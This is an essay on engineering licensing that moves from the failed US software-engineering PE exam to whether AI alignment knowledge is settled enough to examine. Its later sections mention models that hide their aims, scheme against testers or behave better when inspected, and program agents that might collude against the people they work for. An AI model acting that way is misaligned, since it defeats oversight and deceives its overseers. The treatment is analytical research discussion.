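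Their other reasons would have applied even if software engineers had agreed on a body of knowledge. Every candidate had to pass the Fundamentals examination, whose morning paper covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and a student who mastered these would have little time left for computing. A discipline could have its own afternoon paper only if 100 accredited departments taught it, and Knight and Leveson knew of no accredited software engineering degree in the country. Many competent software engineers had no computing degree at all. If a company sold a program in every state, its engineers would need a licence and have to pay a fee in each. It was also unclear who should need a licence, since different people write a system's requirements, design it, code it, test it and manage the work.

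They also pointed out that the law would not cover the programmers it most needed to. Nearly all states exempted federal employees and engineers who worked for companies. The programmers who write the code for a pacemaker usually work for the company that makes it, so they would not need a licence. Very few people write safety-critical software alone and sell it directly to the public.

The engineers the law did cover would face a test of minimal competence, which Knight and Leveson thought would hardly affect the quality of safety-critical software. They expected employers short of programmers to reject any test that many people failed. In most states, a licence also said only "Professional Engineer", so holders had to decide for themselves whether they were competent to approve software, and a board could punish a wrong decision only afterwards.

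The objection that the examination tests only minimal competence is the weakest of these. A minimum standard does some good if some of the people now writing dangerous software fall below it, and Lick's experience in mechanical engineering suggests that a degree and a job do not guarantee that people meet it. Knight and Leveson gave no evidence that software was different. Their point about exemptions is much harder to answer, because it holds no matter how good the examination is.

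They also worried about the courts, which had rejected clients' malpractice suits against programmers because programming was not a licensed profession. If licensing changed that, programmers might need insurance, which in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year. Juries and insurers, few of them engineers, would gradually decide what counted as good practice.

### Whose body of knowledge?

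Cem Kaner, a lawyer and software testing expert, had sat on the task force. When the IEEE Computer Society invited comments on SWEBOK in 2003, his *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* urged readers to ask for the project to be abandoned. He expected an examination based on the guide to turn its contents into a legal standard. A programmer who had adopted a better practice that conflicted with the guide would then risk harsh criticism in court, while one who had followed it could defend himself.

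The SWEBOK committee included only "generally accepted" practices, which it defined as established, traditional ones that many organisations recommended. It left out specialised practices and new ones still being tried out. Kaner thought that in the areas he knew best, such as testing, the result was a list of bureaucratic, document-heavy methods that commercial programmers had already declined to adopt.

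Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, agreed after what he called a quick scan of a few sections. In *Swebok* (2003) he objected that the guide treated design as separate from programming and expected a team to finish a full specification of requirements before starting development. This ruled out the agile methods he favoured, in which a team builds software in short cycles and changes the requirements as it learns. He concluded that the field had several schools of thought and no widespread consensus.

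Kaner also denied that the guide represented the profession. About 500 people had helped develop it. Some 340 voted on the draft, and just over 300 of them, close to 90%, approved it. But some of the voters sold training or consultancy that depended on the guide's methods, and many critics had stayed away, including Kaner, who later called his absence a mistake.

The senior doctors Jamous and Peloille described resisted rules to protect their own position, whereas Kaner feared that rules would lead a court or an examiner to treat an inferior method as correct before the field had finished comparing it with others. That fear is reasonable where a field has rival methods and little evidence to choose between them, but less so for the principles on which all the rival schools agree.

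### The case for a licence

Parnas agreed with the critics about the body of knowledge but still supported licensing. In *Software Engineering* (2021) he wrote that efforts to define such a body of knowledge "seem doomed to fail". Software developers know a huge number of facts, they disagree about which ones matter, and much of the knowledge concerns particular tools and becomes irrelevant within a few years. He proposed that the profession instead agree on a body of capabilities, a list of what a licensed developer must be able to do. Universities could then teach whichever facts and methods they liked, as long as their graduates had those capabilities.

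Parnas thought that a few basic principles last, but that they are abstract and hard to apply, so schools must teach people to use them. Wilensky similarly thought that the best professional knowledge combines books with supervised practice. But the ability to apply principles is harder to test with multiple-choice questions than knowledge of facts. Under Parnas's plan, the authorities that accredit degrees would bear much of the responsibility.

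Parnas thought the need urgent because society depends on software of terrible quality. His examples include the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose badly designed software many people blame for two crashes and hundreds of deaths. He added that licensed engineers are supposed to put public safety before their employer's profit, which some employers would dislike. It is doubtful that a licence would have prevented the crashes, since aviation regulators had already certified the aircraft. American law also mostly exempts company employees from needing a licence. Parnas wrote that any progress on licensing would be "almost inconsequential" without "demand-side legislation", which requires that licensed people produce certain products.

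From about 2007, a consortium of the Texas board, the IEEE Computer Society, the IEEE's American branch and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) worked to create the American examination. Texas had stopped licensing people on experience alone in 2006, so a software engineer there had to pass an examination in some other discipline. Ten state boards wrote the required letters, and NCEES approved the plan in 2009, according to NSPE's *Software Engineering PE Exam Set to Launch in 2013* (2012). C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that supporters cited an IEEE Computer Society survey in which two-thirds of software engineers working in industry favoured an examination.

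In IEEE Spectrum's *Licensing Software Engineers Is in the Works*, Mitchell Thornton, an engineering professor on the IEEE's licensing committee, said the public needs a credential to rely on when hiring a contractor to write software. Phillip Laplante, who chaired the committee that developed the examination, said it would protect the public from contractors with no training or experience. He expected most software engineers, including those in government and large companies, to be unaffected, because only sole practitioners and people in small firms who sold their services directly to the public would have to take it.

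Wittliff, then NSPE's president, wrote that the consortium had never aimed to change the exemptions for industry. The supporters had therefore accepted Knight and Leveson's main point before anyone took the exam. They thought closing a small gap in the law was worthwhile, and they hoped voluntary adoption would have a larger effect. Laplante called the licence a "badge of honor" and predicted that some employers would come to require it.

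### Writing the examination that critics had doubted

*A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) describes how the committee proceeded. In September 2010 a group of software professionals listed 138 activities and 48 knowledge topics in nine areas. The group tested a questionnaire on 22 people and then sent it to 4,386 working email addresses. About 7% of the recipients (323 people) completed it, and 64 of them were licensed engineers.

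Respondents rated each item from 0 to 4 for its importance to a newly licensed software engineer who had to protect the public. The committee kept items that averaged at least 2.50, halfway between "moderately important" and "important", the same threshold that NCEES used in other disciplines. Of the 48 topics, 44 passed, as did 108 of the 138 activities. Ratings differed little by sex, region or length of experience. Respondents also suggested how to divide the exam among the nine areas, and the committee then set its own weights.

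| Area | Respondents' average share (%) | Committee's share (%) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 14.4 | 17 | 14 |
| Design | 15.9 | 14 | 11 |
| Construction | 13.6 | 11 | 9 |
| Testing | 13.6 | 12 | 10 |
| Maintenance | 8.1 | 8 | 6 |
| Configuration management | 7.1 | 8 | 6 |
| Engineering processes | 9.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Quality assurance | 8.0 | 8 | 6 |
| Safety, security and privacy | 9.8 | 14 | 12 |

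The committee gave safety, security and privacy considerably more weight than the respondents had, which makes sense for a licence meant to protect the public. Even so, only 12 of the 80 questions covered these topics.

The next step was to write more than 240 multiple-choice questions, each reviewed by four licensed engineers (Laplante, 2011). Only licensed engineers could write the questions. A new discipline has few licensed engineers, so many of the writers must have earned their licences in other disciplines.

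The examiners found questions with defensible answers, which some critics had thought unlikely. But Knight and Leveson had argued more narrowly that no reasonable multiple-choice test could measure skill in building safety-critical systems. The exam covered software engineering in general, and nobody published evidence that people who passed it built safer systems than people who failed.

The survey is also weaker evidence of consensus than the high pass rate for topics suggests. The addresses came mostly from IEEE lists, and Laplante and colleagues concede that opponents of licensing may have ignored the invitation. Respondents rated topics, whereas Kaner and Fowler had objected to methods. Nearly everyone can agree that analysing requirements is important but still disagree about whether to finish the analysis before writing any code. A committee can write an exam question about the purpose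 of a requirements review without settling that dispute. Psychologists' licensing boards had similarly avoided their own dispute over treatment.

### Eighty-one candidates

Software engineers first sat the examination in April 2013, and half of them passed. NSPE's *October 2013 FE and PE Exam Pass Rates* (2014) lists this as the lowest first-time rate of its disciplines, just below nuclear engineering at 54%. NSPE's *April 2014 PE Exam Pass Rates* (2014) gives a rate of 64% for 2014, and IEEE-USA InSight reported 67% among 18 candidates in 2015. These rates are ordinary for an engineering examination, but with about 16 candidates a year, one more pass raises the rate by six points, so the rates are weak evidence of the quality of the questions.

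NCEES has to review any examination that fewer than 50 people take for the first time across two consecutive sittings. It counted 81 candidates in the first five annual sittings of the software examination. After a committee considered whether more candidates were likely, the board of directors decided in February 2018 to end the examination after the April 2019 sitting. NCEES gave low numbers as the reason and did not mention unsettled knowledge. The examination closed after six years, about when examiners would ordinarily have revised its outline for the first time, so nobody learned how quickly the outline would have become outdated.

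Few people took the software engineering examination, probably mainly because few were legally required to hold the licence. In 2001, according to Knight and Leveson, about 40% of civil engineers had a licence, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. State agencies want a licensed engineer's approval on designs for roads and public buildings, while a company that makes radios can employ engineers without a licence. There was still a large gap in the year to September 2024, for which NCEES's *Squared* (2025) recorded nearly 14,000 first-time takers for its five civil engineering examinations and 39 for computer engineering. In NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), Miller said that it is hard to get people to take an examination if the boards are not regulating the profession.

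The general engineering test made things worse. Miller also said that people with software engineering degrees were not taking this test, the Fundamentals examination, which was required before the second. Aaron Collins, a member of the IEEE-USA licensing committee, likewise called it an obstacle, because many competent software engineers have backgrounds that do not prepare them for it.

Texas licensed more than 60 people on experience alone between 1998 and 2006, or about eight a year. The national examination attracted about 16 candidates a year, although at least ten states had said they would offer it. This rough comparison suggests that more people per state sought a license when there was no test. But eight a year is very few for a state the size of Texas, so removing both examinations would not have created much demand.

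Immature knowledge is a weaker explanation for the end of the software engineering examination. NCEES had earlier discontinued its examinations in aeronautical, manufacturing and ceramic engineering, according to NSPE, and aeronautical engineering almost certainly had settled knowledge. Much of the software material also survived in the computer engineering examination, which covers software design, quality assurance, operating systems and computer security. Collins therefore recommended it to software engineers who could pass the Fundamentals test. NCEES was still offering the computer engineering examination in 2024 and planned new specifications for October 2025.

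A small number of test-takers does not always end an examination on its own. Nuclear engineering and agricultural engineering each had only 19 first-time takers in the year to September 2024, and both examinations continued. The nuclear examination had the committed support of the American Nuclear Society. A committee of the society had spent four years preparing it to be given on computers, and volunteers had assembled a 643-page handbook. The software examination also had societies behind it, but ACM had refused to take part.

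Disagreement about knowledge may therefore have hurt licensing indirectly. Parnas argued that the failure to agree on capabilities made the work of licensing and accreditation authorities impossible, and Kaner had hoped that a public record of controversy would discourage engineering societies from pressing for licences. Legislators who saw the profession divided had little reason to require one. But the exemption for company employees applies to engineers in general, including those in the most settled disciplines, so a dispute about software cannot have caused it. The same exemption would apply to proposals to license AI engineers, most of whom also work for companies.

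Laplante still wanted to keep the licence after the first sittings. In *Licensing professional software engineers* (2014), he argued that state boards, whose members are mostly civil engineers, needed help to understand software, develop other routes to a licence and refine the exemptions. NCEES withdrew the examination before any of these changes had brought in enough candidates. ACM's fear that licensing would give the public a false sense of security was never tested, because hardly anybody held a licence.

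## Is AI alignment a preparadigmatic field?

The Association for Computing Machinery opposed licences for software engineers, saying the idea was premature. Many researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend, say something similar about their whole field. They call it preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, meaning that it has no shared theories, methods or standards for judging solutions. If they are right, the field may not have an agreed body of knowledge on which to base a licensing exam.

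### Kuhn and the electricians

Kuhn trained as a physicist. In 1958 he began a year at a research centre among social scientists, and was struck by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers, yet they seldom argued about such things. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, attributed the difference to paradigms. A paradigm is a past achievement, such as Newton's work on light, that a scientific community accepts as a model of good problems and solutions. Normal science is research that takes such a model for granted.

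The book's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, describes the study of electricity before it had a paradigm. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was fundamental and explained repulsion as some kind of mechanical rebound. Others gave attraction and repulsion equal weight. A third group treated electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Each group could explain its favourite effects but had trouble with the rest. Without agreement on what mattered, people also missed things. For example, hardly any early account mentions that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again.

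Several of the fluid theorists tried to bottle the fluid, and their efforts led to the Leyden jar, which stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than anything else to win over the next generation to his theory. The theory could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but electricians stopped arguing about first principles and moved on to more precise experiments.

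Normal science consists largely of solving what Kuhn called puzzles, problems that certainly have a solution and come with rules about what counts as one. A jigsaw with pieces from two different boxes is not a puzzle, because it may have no solution. Kuhn thought that a cure for cancer and a lasting peace were often not puzzles either. Scientists can leave such problems alone, but engineers and many doctors have to work on urgent problems with whatever tools they have.

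"Preparadigmatic" is slightly misleading even on Kuhn's own account. In a 1969 postscript he accepted that the rival schools in an immature field have paradigms too. A mature field differs because its paradigm reliably supplies solvable puzzles. One sympathetic reader had found that he used "paradigm" in at least 22 ways. Alignment researchers mostly seem to have in mind the broadest of his senses, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a network of theory, values and goals that guides scientists' daily work.

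### Why alignment researchers use the word

Some alignment researchers explain the label "preparadigmatic" by comparing alignment with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time or memory it takes to solve a problem. A complexity theorist can judge a new paper without knowing who wrote it. The result is usually one of a few kinds, such as a new algorithm or a proof that every algorithm for some problem must take at least a certain time, and complexity theorists learn in their training what each kind adds to the field. Readers of new alignment research, however, often look at the author's name first, to work out which school the work comes from and so how to judge it.

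The schools differ partly because the goal "make AIs behave well" doesn't define "AIs" or "behave well". One researcher may want neural networks that answer questions to follow the judgement a person would reach after careful thought. Another may ask how an agent that is part of the world it reasons about should handle uncertainty about logic. A complete solution to one problem might not help solve the other.

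Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort the many definitions of alignment into three ideals.

| Ideal | What researchers want to align | What they want it to match |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that they can measure in a present system | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | Systems as people really deploy them | An outside moral or social standard |
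| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future systems with general or superhuman abilities | Goals that do not lead the system to take control |

These ideals can conflict. Making a language model less likely to invent facts is progress towards task reliability, and probably towards social judiciousness, since the model will spread less misinformation. But someone who fears a takeover may object that a better-informed model is also better at noticing when people are testing it and at scheming against them. Kuhn wrote that before a field has a paradigm, progress is easy to see within a school and very hard to see across the whole field. Jha and colleagues' argument is conceptual, however, and they list the effect of such improvements on scheming as a question for future experiments.

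Franklin's rivals could also experiment directly on a Leyden jar, whereas the alignment schools disagree most about systems more capable than any that researchers can yet experiment on. Some of these schools fear that developers will have only one chance to get such a system right. The schools also disagree about how much experiments on today's models reveal about later ones, so a result that one regards as strong evidence may hardly interest another.

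Recent disagreements in AI safety extend beyond forecasts, which specialists in any field can dispute, to whether the field's central problem still needs much work. According to Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough to keep AI under control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no more progress. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

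Researchers are also still proposing basic rules of evidence. In 2023 Nora Ammann began a series of essays on what counts as evidence in alignment research and how to measure progress. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would turn her ideas into enforceable norms, such as registering experiments in advance and keeping claims in proportion to the evidence. This is weak support for calling the field preparadigmatic, because medical researchers also register their trials in advance. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) is better support, since it calls for shared terminology, journals and conferences to join researchers who study how models behave with those who study their internal representations.

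The alignment researcher John Wentworth advises people in a preparadigmatic field to spend a lot of effort explaining their assumptions, tools and strategy, because readers don't share them. Writers on optics before Newton did much the same, each feeling obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Critics of Wentworth's advice prefer the example of Franklin, whose theory of electricity won acceptance by explaining a device that puzzled everyone in the field. They recommend finding out which problems the other schools consider important and solving those by one's own methods. Kuhn's history supports the critics on how a field gets its paradigm, but following Wentworth's advice still helps readers who need to know what a new result assumes.

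### Reasons to doubt the label

Part of the field may already have a paradigm. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) sets out to describe the "dominant paradigm of value" in alignment research. The researchers began with four papers, each cited more than 1,000 times, and read 94 papers by hand, scoring their philosophical positions. Three of the first four concern reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and developers train it to produce more of what those people preferred. The fourth belongs to the same line of work.

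That method fits Kuhn's description rather well, because it attracted many followers and left them plenty of problems to solve. The study is weaker evidence about alignment as a whole, because the researchers picked the starting papers by their own judgement and by citation counts. A study that started from work on takeover might have found a different paradigm or none. Jha and colleagues classify one of the four, the paper on training language models to follow instructions, under task reliability, so research on task reliability may have a paradigm that research on takeover lacks. That would be consistent with Kuhn's view in the postscript that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners, typically about a hundred people, and only indirectly a subject.

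Some alignment researchers reject the label "preparadigmatic" altogether. They argue that Kuhn's theory rests mainly on the case studies in his book, that not everyone accepts it, and that many people who use the label have not read him and misunderstand one another. They also expect theories of AI agents to be untidy, as in biology, with most of the work coming after researchers share a rough general picture and are still looking for the mechanisms. In their view, no one could have developed a testable theory of artificial agents before such agents existed. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, now has capable systems to examine, and they think Kuhn's ideas suit it better than alignment as a whole.

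The sceptics' most important reason is that alignment researchers agree on what they want to build, an extremely capable AI that is good for people, though they are confused about how to build it. The engineers of the Apollo programme similarly agreed on the goal of reaching the Moon. Physicists, by contrast, want to discover how the world behaves, and before they share a paradigm they may disagree even about what an explanation is.

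The comparison with Apollo is only partly right. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, as Jha and colleagues point out, so people who put other ideals first must mostly think a takeover implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. But researchers who work on social harms also have other goals, and they may dislike a system that does exactly what its developer intended. Apollo also differed in that its engineers could test a rocket stage on the ground, and everyone would know whether the astronauts had landed.

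A forum discussion, *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, is less hopeful, comparing the expectation that researchers will solve alignment to expecting somebody to publish a paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". Kuhn likewise doubted that a lasting peace was a puzzle. If alignment resembles peace more than the Moon landing, it may never become a normal science. A legislature that waited for a paradigm before licensing anybody could then wait forever, whereas doctors are licensed without having solved illness in general.

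### What counts as AI safety?

It is hard to say whether a field has a paradigm without knowing who belongs to it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, report that researchers have no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. They compare three definitions.

Under the broadest definition, called the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Many researchers would probably accept this definition, but in practice they often follow narrower ones. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals mainly with disasters that future systems might cause. Under the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, and a project counts only if it uses that discipline's methods. Safety engineers identify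 hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition. They argue that it explains what unites a philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents would seek power and a programmer who writes software to detect unusual inputs, since both are trying to prevent harm. The Catastrophic Conception would leave out much central research, because most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. It would also separate problems with a common cause. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception would leave out the philosopher and people who draft government policy.

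They also argue that the broad definition would reduce harm, because funders would judge each project on its merits and governments would consult more of the relevant experts. This argument is weaker because it assumes that one community could compare the merits of a privacy study and a theory of power-seeking. Kuhn argued that scientists solve problems quickly partly because they answer only to colleagues who share their standards.

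AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study social harms, currently behave like separate communities, each mostly citing its own members. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) aims to bring them together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would go further, with shared conferences and publications and no separate ethics and safety teams at AI companies. Jha and colleagues call the plan to unify the two literatures premature, and recommend that conferences give each kind of alignment its own reviewers.

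The dispute would affect a licensing body from the start. A committee for AI safety might survey practitioners to choose examination topics, using the same threshold as the software engineers' committee, an average rating of 2.50 out of 4. In this invented example, specialists in social harms give "auditing for bias" a 4 and "testing whether a model can copy itself" a 1, and specialists in catastrophic risk do the reverse. If 60% of the replies come from the first group, bias auditing averages 2.8 and self-copying 2.2, so only bias auditing goes into the examination. If 60% come from the second group, only self-copying does. The content of the examination would therefore depend on whom the committee surveyed, and nobody could say whom it should survey without first deciding what AI safety is.

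The same gap already exists in law. The European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and calls for appropriate technical tools, but Jha and colleagues observe that its treatment of auditing does not distinguish between different ideals of alignment. Checking a model for demographic bias requires different methods from testing whether it can copy itself, so an employer could not tell from the title "alignment auditor" which methods a person had learned.

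A legislature could avoid the dispute by licensing a particular job instead of the whole field. An exam would be easiest to write for the Engineering Conception, because safety engineers already have methods to teach. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering, so a person who passed the exam might know little about the hazards that most worry the alignment schools.

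### Does a profession need a paradigm?

Calling alignment preparadigmatic may not rule out a fair licensing exam. The argument that it does assumes that researchers without a paradigm have no agreed knowledge to test, which Kuhn's own writing makes doubtful. In the postscript he discusses early nineteenth-century chemists, who all used the same rules about the proportions in which elements combine. They owed those rules to John Dalton's atomic theory, yet disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Kuhn commented that the need for agreement "depends on what it is the community does". An examiner could have asked any of these chemists how much oxygen would combine with a given weight of hydrogen.

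Kuhn also limited his claim about institutions to the sciences. Specialists there, he wrote, usually founded their own societies and journals and claimed a place in the curriculum when they first accepted a single paradigm. He excluded medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a social need. This fits the history of American doctors and psychologists, who got their licences before their theories were settled. People cite Kuhn to show that a profession must wait for a paradigm, but his book does not make that claim.

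The chemists could ignore their dispute because it did not affect their weighing. AI safety practitioners can ignore theirs only when it would not change what they do. An engineer testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent can follow the same procedure and record the same failures whatever the truth about superhuman AI. But an engineer certifying that a far more capable model is not hiding its aims has to decide whether good behaviour in tests counts as evidence. Some researchers would accept it, while others would reply that a deceptive model would behave well in tests too. An examiner could therefore write a fair question about the first task, but would have to take a side in the field's main dispute to write one about the second.

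Even without a paradigm, a state could still license the second engineer, since legislators can take sides or accept a weak test, as West Virginia did with its doctors. But doing so may be unwise. The profession ignored the few electricians who kept to older views after Franklin's theory had beaten its rivals on a problem that all of them recognised. A licensing board could exclude a school of alignment research before anyone had run a comparable test.

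Calling the field preparadigmatic also implies that its knowledge will not last. Some alignment researchers expect the field to eventually discard more than 80% of its current output. If that took ten years, the half-life of the knowledge would be about 4.3 years, and if it took five, about 2.2 years. With the shorter half-life, an examination revised every seven years would, on average, be mostly out of date. The 80% is a guess about research papers, and an examiner would try to test only knowledge that will last, but that knowledge is hard to identify in advance in a field without agreed standards.

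## Which parts of AI safety knowledge are settled enough to examine?

A licensing board would not have to examine candidates on all of AI safety. Like Kuhn's chemists, AI safety practitioners may share a good deal of knowledge despite their disputes. An examiner can look for that knowledge by checking each part of the field against four criteria: the material is written down where candidates can study it, competent people from rival schools agree on it, questions about it have defensible answers, and it will stay correct until the next revision, assumed in the table to be seven years away.

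The table below applies these tests to ten parts of the field, and a part passes only if it meets all four. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. Material can pass without being useful at work, as Latin grammar would have in the nineteenth century.

| Part of the field's knowledge | Recorded | Agreed | Defensible answers | Lasts seven years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and machine-learning foundations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
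| Proved theorems about AI agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Hazard analysis and safety standards | Yes | Among safety engineers | Mostly | Yes | Pass |
| Design and interpretation of benchmarks | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | In between |
| Safety cases | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unclear | In between |
| Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No | Fail |
| Methods for reducing known kinds of misbehaviour | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Fail |
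| Tools for interpreting a model's internals | Partly | No | Partly | No | Fail |
| Theories of how training changes a model | Yes | No | Partly | Unclear | Fail |
| Whether alignment training generalises | Partly | No | No | No | Fail |

### Statistics and machine learning

Suppose a company sends its chatbot 300 requests for help with making a nerve agent, and the chatbot refuses every one. An examiner could ask how often it might still comply. If it complies with a share p of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but it cannot claim it is zero. At a rate of 1%, the chatbot would comply with 10,000 out of a million such requests.

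Statisticians agreed on this calculation long before chatbots existed, and it will not change. Much of the basic knowledge in machine learning is equally settled, such as the rule that developers should not test a model on its training examples.

Practitioners also get the statistics wrong. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing AI systems. The benchmarks typically report a single figure with no confidence interval, so a reader cannot tell whether it rests on 300 refusals or 30. Psychologists' licensing boards also tested statistics, though it had little proven connection to helping clients. The connection is much closer in AI safety, where testing models is a large part of the job.

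The calculation assumes that the 300 test requests resemble the ones real attackers will send, which the company cannot verify with textbook statistics.

### Theorems about programs that read each other

Proofs are the most durable knowledge in the field. In September 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine invited colleagues to work on AI safety and described some of its theorems in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026). One concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

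Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would reject a partner that behaves identically but has different spacing in its code. A better program, called FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove in a standard system of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate. As long as the system proves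 only true things about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that betrays it. Levine adds that researchers have now checked cooperation proofs of this kind by computer.

An examiner could ask whether FairBot cooperates with a program that always betrays, and the correct answer will always be no. But few practitioners would ever use this fact, because today's AI agents do not search for proofs about each other's code before they act. Levine calls the theorem a proof of concept and warns that agents able to understand each other's code so well might also collude against the people they work for.

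The questions closer to practice are still open. Levine asks how long a proof FairBot must be able to search for before two copies with limited computing power cooperate, and what it would mean, mathematically, for an AI system to have a goal or a belief. He calls activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs, "often brittle and unreliable". The theorems pass all four tests but would make up very little of a useful examination.

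### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers have methods that are both settled and directly useful in practice. One is the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a cooling system fails only if both of its pumps fail. If each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, the system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If both pumps also depend on one power supply with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the system's chance rises to about 11 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the supply. An examiner could describe the two pumps and check whether candidates ask if they share a power supply.

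Standards committees have written down a good deal of this knowledge. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels by how often they may fail. A rarely used shut-off valve meets level 3 if it fails between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 of the times it is needed. The first parts of the standard were published in 1998 and the second edition in 2010, a longer gap than between revisions of an engineering exam.

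Umair Siddique, an independent researcher in Canada, doubts that a person's ability to use such methods can be reduced to a score. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, divides safety competence into five dimensions:

- **Domain knowledge:** how the system works and how failures spread through it.
- **Standards expertise:** which standards apply and how to comply with them.
- **Operational experience:** how systems fail in practice, learned from incidents and repairs.
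- **Contextual understanding:** why the same fault is worse in one place than in another.
- **Judgement:** a sense of how likely and how severe a hazard is, corrected over the years by what actually happened.

Siddique thinks no single engineer is best on every dimension, and teams have to combine people with different strengths. For example, a compliance specialist may know a car-safety standard by heart but miss a new way for the brakes to fail, while an academic may understand the brakes but never have seen them fail on the road.

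He also argues that a safety analysis rarely has one right answer. Five experienced engineers analysing the same system will draw five different fault trees, because they break the system up differently and have different experience. Nobody can confirm before a product is in use that an analysis has found every hazard. The right severity rating also depends on the setting. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm is low severity in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of a person with dementia who may not react to a warning.

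The robot is a weak objection to an examination, because Siddique says each of its ratings is correct in its own setting, so an examiner only has to name the setting. The five fault trees are a stronger objection, although he offers them as an observation, not an experimental result. Because of them, an examiner can't ask candidates to draw the correct tree, but could still give them a tree without the power supply and ask what is missing. Such questions can't test operational experience or judgement, which is one reason to require supervised practice as well as an examination.

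### Does AI safety neglect safety engineering?

Hazard analysis is also a weak examination subject because many people who work on AI safety have never learned it. Yu and colleagues argue that the designers of AI safety benchmarks overlook decades of work on modelling, measuring and reducing risk. Some systems safety engineers complain more broadly that their methods are routine in defence, aerospace and nuclear power, but that AI companies hardly use them and are sceptical when somebody offers them.

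These engineers hold that serious accidents usually come from a combination of parts, operators and commercial incentives that each looked acceptable alone, rather than from one broken part. Nancy Leveson, who co-chaired the computing society's task force on licensing, has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its components. On this view, testing a language model by itself tests only one component. The engineers want someone other than the designers to challenge each release, and they want companies to decide in advance what evidence a release needs and who can stop it.

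They add that the two fields already share problems under different names. An engineer who writes requirements for a drone assumes it will follow each one in the most literal and inconvenient way possible, and spends a lot of time closing loopholes. AI researchers call the same behaviour specification gaming, meaning that a system satisfies its instructions in a way nobody intended.

Some AI safety researchers reply that the methods do not fit. A fault tree requires someone to list the possible failures and estimate the probability of each, and nobody can give the probability that a model is hiding its aims. A model, unlike a pump, may also behave better when an inspector is watching. Harding and Kirk-Giannini made a similar point about autonomous agents, and even the engineers who complain of neglect concede that many of their colleagues underestimate how new the alignment problem is. The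 reply is convincing about fault trees for hidden aims, but not about independent review, which would be worth having even if the probabilities were unknown.

Neglect of hazard analysis could itself keep the subject out of an examination. If a committee chose the topics by surveying AI practitioners, those who had never drawn a fault tree would probably rate hazard analysis unimportant.

### Benchmarks

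Benchmarks are the field's most common product, so a licensed practitioner would need to understand them. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks by how much the designers knew about the risk in advance. Of these, 170 (81%) tested a known risk with fixed prompts, such as a stock list of attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Another 33 searched for new versions of a known risk. Five drew on problems that machine-learning researchers had documented but safety testers had ignored, and two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen.

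Benchmarks also report results differently from safety engineers, who describe a risk by its probability and severity. In 166 of the benchmarks, or 79%, the main or only measure was the share of tests a model passed or failed, which counts a rude joke and a working bomb recipe equally. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and only 14 included a principled reason for their scale. Just 72 listed the risks they left out.

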